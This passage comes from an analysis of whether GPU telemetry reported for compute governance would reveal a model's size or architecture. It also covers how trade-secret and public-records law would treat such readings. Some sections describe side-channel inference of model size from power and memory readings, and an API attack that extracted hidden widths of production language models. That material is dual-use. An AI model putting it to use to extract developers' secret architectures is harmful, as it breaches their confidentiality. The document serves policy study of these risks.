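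Gargiulo and Kulp consider the dip in power during the optimizer update the clearest sign of training. In a large cluster, power also falls at the end of each step while the chips exchange their results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, and this happens every few seconds. *LLM-PowerTrace* also shows drops at longer intervals, because computation largely stops whenever the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state.

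Both studies also tested their detectors on training disguised as other work, and the detectors caught most of it. Against the hardest unfamiliar disguises, the detection rate fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. An extra check for optimizer updates raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rate to at least 98%.

### The claim that telemetry protects privacy

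Rahman and Tajdari call their telemetry "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because the detector never accesses weights, training data, hyperparameters or the program's logic. They conclude that a regulator can tell whether a GPU is training a model without seeing the content it processes. This is an advantage over inspecting the software, particularly for cloud customers who don't want anyone to read their data.

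However, an observer might be able to infer hyperparameters without accessing them. Memory use, for example, depends on the number of layers, their width and the batch size. Neither study reports testing whether an observer could infer the architecture from its readings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several of the attacks described in the previous section, yet they too describe NVML telemetry as privacy-preserving.

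One of Rahman and Tajdari's design choices suggests that the readings differ between models. The version of their detector intended for deployment first decides whether a workload is AI, then whether it is training. For the second decision, they removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, partly to stop the detector from overfitting to the specific models in their tests. The levels could cause overfitting only if they varied between models. A verifier would still receive these levels, even though the second stage of the detector doesn't use them.

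The closest thing to a direct test is an older study, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which used telemetry from 3,430 training jobs on a supercomputer with V100 GPUs. The jobs trained 26 variants of neural network, including ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. The classifiers received seven signals, five of which Rahman and Tajdari also use: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, temperature and power. Given 540 readings spread over a minute, the best classifier picked the right variant 93% of the time, even though the most common variant made up only about 7% of the jobs.

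All the labelled jobs in this study were AI training, and the classifiers had to distinguish one network from another. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that telemetry can separate AI from non-AI work, but it is better evidence that telemetry can reveal which model is running.

Tang and colleagues took nine readings a second, but their best classifier ignored their order. It reduced each minute to 28 numbers that described how much each signal varied and how the signals moved together. At one reading a second, it would take nine minutes to collect as many readings as they collected in one, so slower sampling would probably not prevent this kind of identification in a run that lasts for weeks. Newer chips average their power readings over longer periods, which would remove some of the variation.

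The 93% may be too high. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 recordings. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the recordings from each job together when they split the data. If they didn't, they may have tested the classifier on near-copies of its training recordings. As in Energon, the identification was closed-set.

Other researchers could run a better test with Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. Each model has 40 ordinary recordings, ten for inference and ten for each form of training. Researchers could fit a classifier to some of these and test whether it identifies the model in the rest. A harder test would be to leave several models out of the fitting and estimate their parameter counts. The results would need careful interpretation because four of the 17 models had a smaller batch size.

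Some forms of monitoring would create the reference recordings needed for closed-set identification. Kimpson proposes that a verifier record the operator's declared workloads in advance and later flag anything that looks different, so the verifier needs no examples of training to build the detector. In his tests, this method flagged all the ordinary training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But when he recorded the reference on a single day, the method flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so he recommends recording over several sessions. Anyone who stole these recordings could use them to recognise the operator's models elsewhere.

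### Estimating size from the length of a step

An observer may be able to estimate a model's size by timing its training steps, without any reference recordings. *LLM-PowerTrace* found that larger models and batches draw more power only until the chip approaches its limit, after which they mostly make each step longer. On a heavily loaded chip, step duration is therefore more informative than power level. Both detectors already use this timing, since Rahman and Tajdari's features include regular cycles in power and Gargiulo and Kulp's include the rate at which the signal repeats.

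Let *N* be the number of parameters and *B* the number of tokens in each step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

6 × *N* × *B* ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × step time.

Here, utilisation means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that the workload achieves. Suppose a report covers 1,024 H100s, each with a peak of 989 × 10¹² operations a second, and power dips every 10 seconds. If utilisation is 40%, one step takes

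1,024 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 10 ≈ 4.05 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Dividing by 6 gives

*N* × *B* ≈ 6.75 × 10¹⁷.

The model has about 169 billion parameters if each step processes 4 million tokens, and half as many if each step processes 8 million. The observer has to guess the batch size and the utilisation, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on them.

| Tokens per step | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
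|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 253 billion | 338 billion | 422 billion |
| 4 million | 127 billion | 169 billion | 211 billion |
| 8 million | 63 billion | 84 billion | 105 billion |
| 16 million | 32 billion | 42 billion | 53 billion |

The estimates range from 32 to 422 billion parameters, a factor of 13. That range is too wide to support many conclusions, although an observer who knows a developer's habits could narrow it.

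NVML's utilisation figure gives the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all. It doesn't solve the problem, because a GPU can be busy all the time while achieving well under half its peak speed.

Guessing a chip's utilisation can be misleading. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, a 13-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model both took 1.24 seconds per step with gradient accumulation. If these runs used the same 512-token sequences as the rest of the study, the smaller model processed 4,096 tokens per step and the larger one 8,192. By the formula, the same chip then achieved about 260 trillion operations a second on the smaller model and 560 trillion on the larger. An observer who assumed equal utilisation would calculate the same *N* × *B* for both, although the true values differ by a factor of more than two.

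The observer also needs readings frequent enough to show the training steps. One reading a second can't track a cycle shorter than two seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data centre with training steps of roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds. Its detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, but needed a meter that took at least two readings a second. Even when the steps are longer, a short dip in power may barely show in an averaged reading, since a dip of a tenth of a second lowers a one-second average by at most 10%.

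Sometimes the rhythm is visible outside the data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion. The measurements showed a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds, which was at first mistaken for a grid stability fault. An electricity company could therefore learn the step time without receiving any telemetry, though it would still have to find out how many chips were involved.

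Operators can also hide the training rhythm when they smooth power demand for ordinary engineering reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster.

### What memory readings add

The step time gives only the product of parameters and tokens. Memory use could separate them, because it depends on the parameters in a different way. During training, a chip stores the weights, their gradients (the corrections calculated in the backward pass) and several running averages that the optimizer uses. A common arrangement takes 16 bytes per parameter. In the example, a model with 169 billion parameters would need

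16 × 169 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.7 × 10¹² bytes,

or 2.7 terabytes, while one with 84 billion would need half as much.

How easily an observer could see this depends on how the operator divides the model among chips. If each group of 64 chips holds one complete copy, the larger model would take up about 42 gigabytes on each chip and the smaller one about 21. The difference would be obvious on an 80-gigabyte H100 if the observer knew the size of the groups and could separate the model's memory from the rest.

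If the operator instead spreads a single copy over all 1,024 chips, the larger model takes only 2.6 gigabytes on each. Each chip also stores intermediate results for the backward pass, which would fill much more of the memory. An error of one gigabyte per chip would change the estimate by 64 billion parameters, so the reading would be nearly useless.

The start of a run might help separate the two kinds of memory, since software generally loads the weights before it processes the first batch. Rahman and Tajdari's features include the growth of memory use in the first 30 seconds and the time it takes to level off. They added these features to catch disguised training, but a similar record could help an observer estimate the size of the weights. Many programs reserve memory in advance, though, which would hide the separate stages.

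Checkpoints might also reveal a model's size. When the software saves a checkpoint, the weights and the optimizer's averages usually have to leave the GPU through its connection to the host, and two of the nine signals measure that traffic. If the software saves 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the 169-billion-parameter model contains about 2 terabytes, however the operator has divided it. An observer could estimate that total by adding up the traffic from all the chips while computation is paused. The estimate would be rough, because NVML reports only the rate at the moment of each reading, and it would be too high if several chips saved the same data. Nobody has tested this estimate, or the one from memory use, on a real training run.

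With a reliable parameter count from either source, the observer could calculate the batch size from the step time. In the example, 6.75 × 10¹⁷ divided by 169 billion gives 4 million tokens per step. The observer would then have inferred both hyperparameters from the readings, although the detector never accessed either.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* in the formula counts only the active parameters, those each token uses. The eight-expert layer described earlier stores 3.4 times as many weights as it uses for a token. If every layer had this design, a model with 169 billion active parameters would store about 574 billion. An observer could estimate the active count from step times and the stored count from memory use, and could tell from the difference that the model used experts.

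Working out the number of experts would be harder. A layer that stores 16 experts and uses four has a ratio of about 3.7, only 8% higher than the ratio for a layer that stores eight and uses two. An observer would need to know both parameter counts to within a few percent to tell these designs apart. Developers can also change the size of the experts.

Mixture-of-experts models also make utilisation harder to guess. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that dense models, which use all their weights for every token, spend well over half of each training step computing, while some mixture-of-experts models spend more than half of it communicating. If the true utilisation in the example were 20%, an observer who assumed 40% would estimate twice the actual number of active parameters.

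Without memory readings, the observer might not notice that a model uses experts. Gargiulo and Kulp's largest model has 21 billion parameters but uses only four of its 32 experts for each token. It took 1.06 seconds to process what appears to have been 3,072 tokens. An observer who mistook it for a dense model would calculate a speed of about 365 trillion operations a second. That is between the speeds of the two dense models above, so it would seem plausible.

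### Why the layers stay hidden

One reading a second is too slow to show individual layers, even in a large model. Suppose the model in the example has 96 layers. The forward pass takes about a third of the 10-second step, so each layer takes at most 35 milliseconds in the forward pass and about twice that in the backward pass. The H100's default power reading averages the past second, so it would blend about 29 layers of the forward pass. If the software splits the batch into smaller parts, the chips go through the layers several times per step and spend even less time on each.

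Totals over the whole step don't determine the shape of the model either. By the formula from the first section, a model with 96 layers and a width of about 12,100 and a model with 48 layers and a width of about 17,100 both have 169 billion parameters. They need nearly the same arithmetic per step and the same memory for their weights. The deeper model would produce about 40% more intermediate results for the backward pass, but developers often discard some of these and recompute them later to save memory, so the memory reading wouldn't reliably reveal the difference.

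An observer who had reference recordings of both shapes might still tell them apart. Wider matrices often use a chip more efficiently, so the two models could differ slightly in power or speed. Tang and colleagues' classifier probably relied on small differences like these. The observer would have no reference recordings for a design that nobody has measured.

### How much a one-second report gives away

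Reports of this kind plausibly reveal a model's family or size, the second of the four grades of leakage. Results from Energon and from Tang and colleagues suggest that a long enough recording could identify a model the observer has already measured. For an unfamiliar model, the step time alone would give a rough size, perhaps within a factor of several. Memory readings and knowledge of how the operator divided the model could make that estimate much better. Recovering layer-by-layer structure would require faster readings or a log of individual programs. Nothing in either detection study suggests that one-second telemetry could reveal weights.

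A verifier needs the total number of operations to check a threshold on computing power, but that total also gives a rough indication of the model's size. If the cluster in the example trained for 60 days, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A rule of thumb published in 2022 suggests about 20 training tokens per parameter, which would imply a model with 132 billion parameters. Many developers now use far more tokens, and at 200 per parameter, the same total would imply only 42 billion parameters. Step times and memory readings would let the verifier distinguish between these possibilities, though it doesn't need to know the model's size to check the threshold.

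How much an operator would lose depends partly on what outsiders can learn in other ways. Developers often withhold the parameter counts of their most widely used models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's minimum size from how well it continues famous texts. That method requires access to a working model, whereas telemetry could indicate a new model's size during training, possibly months before a competitor could prompt it.

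## Mandatory reporting and trade-secret law

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to provide documents, but not readings from chips. If a government required such readings, an operator could object that they reveal a trade secret, its model architecture. Judges would have to apply rules they developed for chemical plants, pesticides and grocery shops. An unreleased design would probably qualify as a trade secret under those rules. This would seldom stop a regulator from collecting the readings, but it would have more effect on what the regulator could do with them afterwards.

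### When an architecture qualifies

American companies can sue over stolen trade secrets under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers technical information of any kind, however the owner stores it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, the information must actually be secret, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must derive economic value from being secret.

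The European Union's test comes from *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The directive's requirements, as listed by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, are nearly the same three. Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, traces the European wording to a 1994 world trade agreement and finds the same elements in the American statute.

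In 2016, Congress changed the American definition of a trade secret so that secrecy depends on whether people who could profit from the information know it, rather than whether the public does. A design that every rival laboratory already knows therefore isn't secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it. The European test likewise refers to the circles that normally deal with such information. Dubey explains that a limited group may know a secret as long as the trade in general does not.

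Most of a transformer's components are public, so nobody can claim attention heads or a stack of 96 layers as a trade secret. But the Directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components. Dubey gives the example of a process that combines familiar steps in an undisclosed order. A developer's combination of depth, width, number of experts and batch size could also qualify, provided it isn't copied from a published model.

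It is less clear whether a power log is itself a trade secret, and apparently no court has ruled on it. The Directive excludes trivial information, and a single reading of 612 watts would count as trivial. It would be harder to dismiss sixty days of readings as trivial if a rival could estimate a model's size from them.

The requirement of reasonable measures could make it harder for an operator that uses shared chips to claim trade-secret protection. Researchers have published several attacks that read a neighbouring tenant's power draw or timing. An operator that still runs a secret model on a shared GPU may have to explain in court why it didn't rent the whole chip. Dubey notes that national courts in Europe differ in how strictly they apply the requirement.

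### Giving the secret to a regulator

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading American decision on trade secrets that a company must give to the government. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data to judge a competitor's application and could publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

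The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, but said that an owner loses the right by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Submitting data to a regulator therefore doesn't end the protection if the regulator has such a duty. What the agency could do with Monsanto's data depended on the legal guarantees in force when the company submitted it.

| Date of submission | Promise in the statute | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
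|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None for test data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise and arbitration didn't cover the loss |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited period of exclusive use, with publication of safety data allowed | No, if the statute authorised it |

A telemetry law that promised secrecy would thus give operators a claim if a later government published the readings. They would have a much weaker claim against the regulator sharing readings with allied governments if the law openly allowed it. The Court held that Monsanto could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the statute offered for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the terms when it submitted the data.

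AI developers might be able to distinguish their case from Monsanto's. The Court described Monsanto's later submissions as a voluntary exchange for the economic advantages of registration. Training a model doesn't require a licence in the same way, so a developer could argue that the government was demanding its secrets and giving nothing in return. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) offers some support, because the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special government benefit. But Monsanto also lost on its oldest data, for which the statute had not promised confidentiality. A developer would have the strongest claim if the reporting law expressly guaranteed confidentiality.

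Even a successful claim might come too late to keep the secret. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have blocked the pesticide programme, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. An operator that won on the same basis would receive money, perhaps years later, for a design its rivals had already seen.

The decision also shows a less obvious risk, that a regulator could use one company's data to benefit another without publishing anything. Suppose an agency fits a workload classifier to labelled readings from one developer, then gives it to other developers to check their own workloads. The classifier could contain some information about the first developer's models. A reporting law could prevent this by limiting what the agency may use the readings for.

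### Officials and public-records requests

The American Trade Secrets Act of 1948 makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without authority. The act, which is in the U.S. Code's title *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers more than trade secrets. It also covers information about a company's processes, operations or "style of work", and information an official gained through an examination. It would almost certainly cover readings from an inspector's electrical-current probe. Officials who violate it face a fine or up to a year in prison, and lose their jobs.

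The act applies to federal employees and a few other groups. It doesn't cover an intruder who breaks into the agency, a state official or a foreign inspector. It punishes only disclosure that the law doesn't authorise, so Congress or a valid regulation can permit release. In *Monsanto* the Court held that the act doesn't guarantee confidentiality to companies that submit data, and that it offers even less assurance against use inside the agency.

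Journalists and competitors can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For 45 years, courts generally required proof that disclosing information the government had required would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court dropped the harm test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

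An operator might face a dispute like *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper sought the food-stamp payments received by each of about 321,000 shops. After hearing two days of evidence, the trial judge ordered the release because the predicted harm was speculative, but the Supreme Court reversed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's official summary of the case, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

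This makes an operator's position much easier. Under the old test, it would have had to prove that a rival could infer something valuable from one-second power readings, and the evidence for that is still weak. Now it mainly has to show that AI companies don't publish such readings. Three justices would have kept a weaker requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business, which many telemetry records might not have met.

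The Court left open whether the assurance is strictly necessary. The U.S. Department of Justice's guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, advises agencies to consider both conditions. An agency can give the assurance expressly, for example in a regulation, or imply it by protecting similar data over many years. A new AI regulator would have no such history, so the operators it regulates would need a written assurance. If the agency instead announces that it will publish the readings, they lose their confidential status when operators submit them.

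Exemption 4 might not cover measurements from a verifier's own probe. It applies to information "obtained from a person", and a requester could argue that the government made the measurements itself. Operators would benefit from asking for a specific exemption in the reporting law.

In the European Union, the Directive doesn't override laws that require disclosure to public authorities or let those authorities inform the public. It treats acquiring a trade secret as lawful when a law requires or permits it. Officials remain bound by any confidentiality duties in other laws. A compelled report therefore doesn't by itself end protection in Europe either, but an operator has to check those other laws to find out how well the report will be protected.

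### Measuring a design from outside

Courts also have to decide whether an outsider may work out a design from a machine's heat, power or radio waves. The closest precedent concerns photographs taken from an aeroplane. In 1969, the chemical company DuPont was building a plant in Texas that would use a secret process for making methanol. Two photographers flew over the site and took 16 pictures for a client they refused to name. The roof wasn't finished, and DuPont claimed that an expert could deduce the process from the pictures.

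The photographers replied that they had been in public airspace, had broken no aviation rule and owed DuPont no duty of confidence. In *E. I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), whose text WIPO reproduces, a federal appeals court held that this didn't matter. A competitor may copy a process by analysing the finished product or doing its own research, but not by taking the process from an owner who is making reasonable efforts to hide it. The judges thought a temporary roof over the whole site would be an unreasonable expense.

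ModelSpy's antenna is comparable to the photographers' camera. An attacker can use it to pick up radio waves outside the building, where they may have every right to stand, and learn something the operator has tried to keep secret. Training also resembles construction because the design can be measured before anyone can buy or examine the finished product. The current federal definition of improper means includes "espionage through electronic or other means", which appears to fit an antenna well.

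The same definition excludes reverse engineering, which the American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017) describes as uniformly accepted. European law is more explicit about the boundary. The EU Directive's chapter *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets* permits observing and testing a product that is public or lawfully in the observer's possession. This allows people to examine an open-weight model they have downloaded, but someone who holds a sensor to another company's power cable can't rely on this rule, because the machine it powers is neither public nor in their possession.

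Harder cases lie in between:

- **A customer who sends prompts to a public model** is studying something that the developer has made available. This looks like reverse engineering, although the developer's terms of service may forbid it. The Directive generally allows such contracts, subject to limits in other laws.
- **A tenant who reads the power draw of a shared GPU** is using an ordinary command on a chip that it has lawfully rented. But the information comes from the neighbour's half of the chip, which the tenant hasn't rented. A court could go either way.
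- **An inspector who collects readings to detect training** acquires them lawfully. If the inspector's employer then uses them to work out the architecture, it may breach a duty to limit their use, and American law counts that as misappropriation.

The last rule has a large gap because the federal trade-secret statute exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies. An operator generally couldn't sue a federal agency under that statute for such an inference, and would have to rely instead on the Fifth Amendment, the Trade Secrets Act and the terms of the reporting law.

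*Christopher* is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the court decided only that DuPont had a valid claim to take to trial, and it was predicting how Texas courts would apply Texas law. The court didn't require owners to guard against spying they couldn't anticipate or detect, but it did expect "ordinary fences and roofs". In 2018 few operators could have anticipated that a neighbour would infer a model from shared hardware. After years of published attacks, a court might expect whole-chip rental, or shielding around a sensitive machine, as an ordinary precaution.

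### What current laws require

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European, American and British approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical method for checking them. Chip telemetry could provide one, but the laws still rely on documents.

| Law | Asks for architecture | Asks for chip telemetry | Protection for secrets |
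|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Not by name | No | Limits on publication in the Defense Production Act |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Confidentiality duty in Article 78 |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Redaction of published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Redaction of published documents |

The executive order made developers of very large models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, as well as who held the weights. It also covered large computing clusters, for which Ansari gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations a second combined with fast networking. About 101,000 H100s running at their 16-bit peak would have reached that speed. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024 but hadn't finished the rule when the order ended.

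The EU AI Act requires the most disclosure about architecture. Annex XI lists the information that providers of general-purpose models must document and give to the authorities on request, including the architecture, number of parameters, main design choices, training time, computing resources used, and known or estimated energy consumption. Some open-source models are exempt.

A regulator with these documents would know much more than one with one-second telemetry. Take the earlier example of a model with 169 billion parameters and about 2.1 × 10²⁴ training operations. If the provider declares both figures, the number of training tokens follows directly:

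2.1 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 169 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.1 trillion.

With telemetry alone, an observer would have only rough estimates to start from.

Article 78 requires the authorities, and others who help apply the act, to protect trade secrets. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. A regulator that only wanted to know whether a cluster was training could struggle to justify collecting raw readings under this standard. The Commission can also evaluate a model directly and ask for access to it, including its source code, which would reveal more than power readings.

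California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer may redact trade secrets from the published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state's copies of incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in 2027, takes much the same approach.

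Redaction works well for documents but doesn't transfer easily to telemetry. A lawyer can find the sentence in a document that gives the layer count and black it out, but any information a power log contains about the model's size is spread over the whole recording. An operator that deleted the repeating pattern of training steps to protect its batch size would also delete evidence that the verifier needs. A law that extended existing redaction rules to telemetry would need to specify which features an operator may remove, or require a different form of report.

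### Who could misuse the readings

Cloud companies already hold many of the relevant records. According to Ansari's summary of *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), providers collect data for billing, fraud detection and service management, including the type and number of chips, the hours each customer uses them, how the chips connect, and the power and network bandwidth they consume. The paper rates monitoring based on such records as "highly feasible".

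Some of these companies also develop AI models, so a provider may be renting chips to a direct competitor. If it used a customer's records to estimate the size of the customer's next model, it could breach both its contract and trade-secret law. But the customer would have trouble finding out, because estimating from readings leaves no copied file to discover, and a provider that built a model of similar size could plausibly claim it chose that size independently. A reporting mandate would increase the risk of such misuse if it required providers to collect more detailed readings or keep them longer than they do now.

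It wouldn't always have to. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The provider doesn't look at the customer's data or code. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 would need

10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 28 million hours

to perform 10²⁶ operations. A customer that has used 5 million H100-hours therefore can't have crossed the threshold, even at double that speed with a smaller number format. The provider already knows that total from its bills, and it says very little about the architecture.

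A breach at the regulator could expose many developers' readings at once. The developers could sue the thief if the thief were identified. But if the readings became public, whatever rivals could easily infer from them would no longer be secret, and no court could restore that secrecy.

Foreign inspectors would be the hardest to hold to account. American economic espionage law defines a delegate of a foreign government as a "foreign agent", but an inspector who takes readings under a treaty has permission to take them. The misuse might happen later, when a ministry in the inspector's country passes the readings to a national AI company, and American or European courts would have little power over that ministry. Effective protection would have to come from the treaty, which could, for example, require raw readings to stay inside the inspected country.

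### How much an additional report would cost

An operator's loss depends on what a rival could learn only from the readings, which may be very little for many models. Developers that publish a model's weights also publish its architecture, since nobody could run the model without it. In Europe, a regulator can already demand the architecture of most other general-purpose models. Cloud customers have exposed their usage to at least one outside company.

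A developer can also lose part of a secret architecture by selling access to the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the widths of several OpenAI models through the company's public interface. The attack exploits the model's final matrix multiplication, which turns a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width, into a score for every token. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only *d* independent directions, however many prompts an attacker sends. An attacker who collects more than *d* lists can therefore find the width by counting the independent directions.

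The interface gave the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to reconstruct the full lists of scores. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final matrix of two older models, Ada and Babbage, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

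An attack that reveals a model's width weakens the developer's claim that the width is secret, at least if the model's interface permits the attack. Information that a customer can readily obtain by lawful means doesn't meet the American definition of a trade secret. The attack doesn't reveal the number of layers, so it doesn't weaken a claim that this number is secret.

Developers could answer that the leaked width makes telemetry more dangerous. In the example of the 169-billion-parameter model, the total size was consistent with 96 layers about 12,100 wide and with 48 layers about 17,100 wide. An observer who learned from the public interface that the width was 12,100 could divide the total by the weights in one layer:

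169 × 10⁹ / (12 × 12,100²) ≈ 96 layers.

Even a rough estimate from telemetry, placing the total between 120 and 240 billion parameters, would imply 68 to 137 layers and rule out the 48-layer design. The calculation assumes a plain transformer, and nobody has tested it with real telemetry, but it shows how two facts that seem fairly harmless separately can reveal a third.

Telemetry would also reveal information earlier than the European documents do. Those documents describe models that a provider puts on the market, and the act excludes models that a company is still using for research. Telemetry would cover the training run and experiments that the developer later abandons. A rival that learned in March that a competitor had started training a model four times as large as its last one could change its own plans months before the launch. Knowing which designs the competitor tried and dropped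 could also help the rival avoid some expensive mistakes.

Mandatory reporting could also mean a greater loss of secrecy for developers that own their data centres. As Ansari notes, cloud companies' records don't cover such sites, so a mandatory report might be the first copy of the telemetry to leave the company.

There is no reliable estimate of what developers would lose by reporting telemetry, and apparently no court has awarded damages for an architecture inferred from it. Reporting probably adds little harm if the model has been released and the regulator already has its architecture and keeps the readings confidential. The trade-secret objection deserves more weight if the design is unreleased or the report goes to a foreign government, although one-second readings alone would reveal only the model's approximate size.

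How much disclosure harms the developer also depends on how long the verifier keeps the readings. Unlike a document describing the model, a stored power log may reveal more in five years than it does today, because the developer may release the model and expose its width, or researchers may find better ways to analyse the log. Article 78's duty to delete would therefore protect operators more if the authorities held telemetry than it does now, when they hold only documents.

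## Coarser and noisier reports

An operator that has to report telemetry could ask to send less precise data, such as one-minute averages, totals for a whole data centre, or readings with random errors added. These changes can hide a model's layers without hindering the verifier much, because detectors can recognise training without that much detail. The length of a training step is harder to hide, because detectors rely on the rhythm of those steps.

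### What each change hides

| Change | Hides | Leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over a minute | Layers and, mostly, the length of a step | Average power, memory use, total energy |
| Summing over a cluster | How the operator divided the model among chips | The length of a step, total energy |
| Dropping memory and host-traffic signals | The number of stored parameters | The length of a step, average power |
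| Removing absolute levels | Average power and memory use | The length of a step |
| Adding fresh noise to each reading | Single brief events | Anything that stays the same for long |

Averaging blurs whatever happens faster than the averaging period. In the earlier example of a 169-billion-parameter model, each layer took at most 35 milliseconds of the forward pass, so one-second averages hide the layers. Hiding the training steps requires longer periods. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, power swings in large training runs repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. One-minute averages would therefore blend several steps in most runs.

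A trace of the rhythm can remain even then. Averaging over a time *T* reduces a regular swing with period *P* to at most *P* / (π*T*) of its size. For an 11-second step and one-minute averages, that is

11 / (π × 60) ≈ 6%.

In the same paper's example, the main swing of an H100 is about 249 watts, which would leave a ripple of about 14 watts in the minute averages. An observer couldn't read the step time directly from this ripple, because steps of 9.3 or 13.5 seconds would produce the same pattern. Real steps also vary in length, which blurs the pattern further.

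Sending one power reading a minute protects less than sending a one-minute average. The individual readings still show the full swing in power, and after a day the observer would have 1,440 of them, enough to work out how far the power dips and how much of the time it stays low.

Very light averaging can even help an attacker. Horvath and colleagues got a clearer signal from their close-range probe when they averaged over three to five clock cycles, or about 3 to 5 billionths of a second. The GPU doesn't perform a given operation in exactly the same cycle every time, so averaging combines signal that is spread across neighboring cycles.

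Summing works well when chips do unrelated work. *EasyRider* describes ordinary cloud data centres that run tens of millions of small jobs, whose combined power changes only over minutes or hours. In a large training run, the chips work in unison and their power swings add up. Spreading the run over several sites doesn't help, because every site's power draw follows the same cycle, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026).

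A total conceals how the operator has divided the model. If the 1,024 chips in the earlier example work in groups of 64, they hold 16 copies of the model and use about 43 terabytes of memory for the weights and the training data attached to them. Eight copies of a model twice as large would use the same amount. But a total makes it easier to hide a small training run. If 16 of the chips trained in secret while the others answered users' questions, those 16 would draw only about 2% of the total power.

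Without the memory and host-traffic signals, an observer would still have the step time, but it gives only the product of parameters and tokens. Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from the supply current alone, but they sampled it millions of times a second. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how accurate their one-second detector would be with fewer than nine signals.

### How much detail a detector needs

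The two detection studies give good evidence that a verifier can manage with less data. Rahman and Tajdari tried windows from 5 seconds to 2 minutes. Their detector was 98.15% accurate with 5-second windows, 98.81% with 10-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second windows. Accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% at every length they tried from 15 seconds up.

These results show how long a verifier has to watch, but not how coarse the readings can be. The telemetry always came once a second, so a 5-second window contained five readings of each signal. Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work. Short windows could still protect an operator, because reporting for five seconds every hour would produce 7,200 readings per chip over a 60-day run, compared with more than 5 million from continuous reporting.

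Gargiulo and Kulp did vary the sampling rate:

| Samples kept | Samples a second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.8 million | 96.6% |
| 1 in 16 | 610,000 | 96.8% |
| 1 in 64 | 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 128 | 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 1 in 256 | 38,000 | 94.6% |

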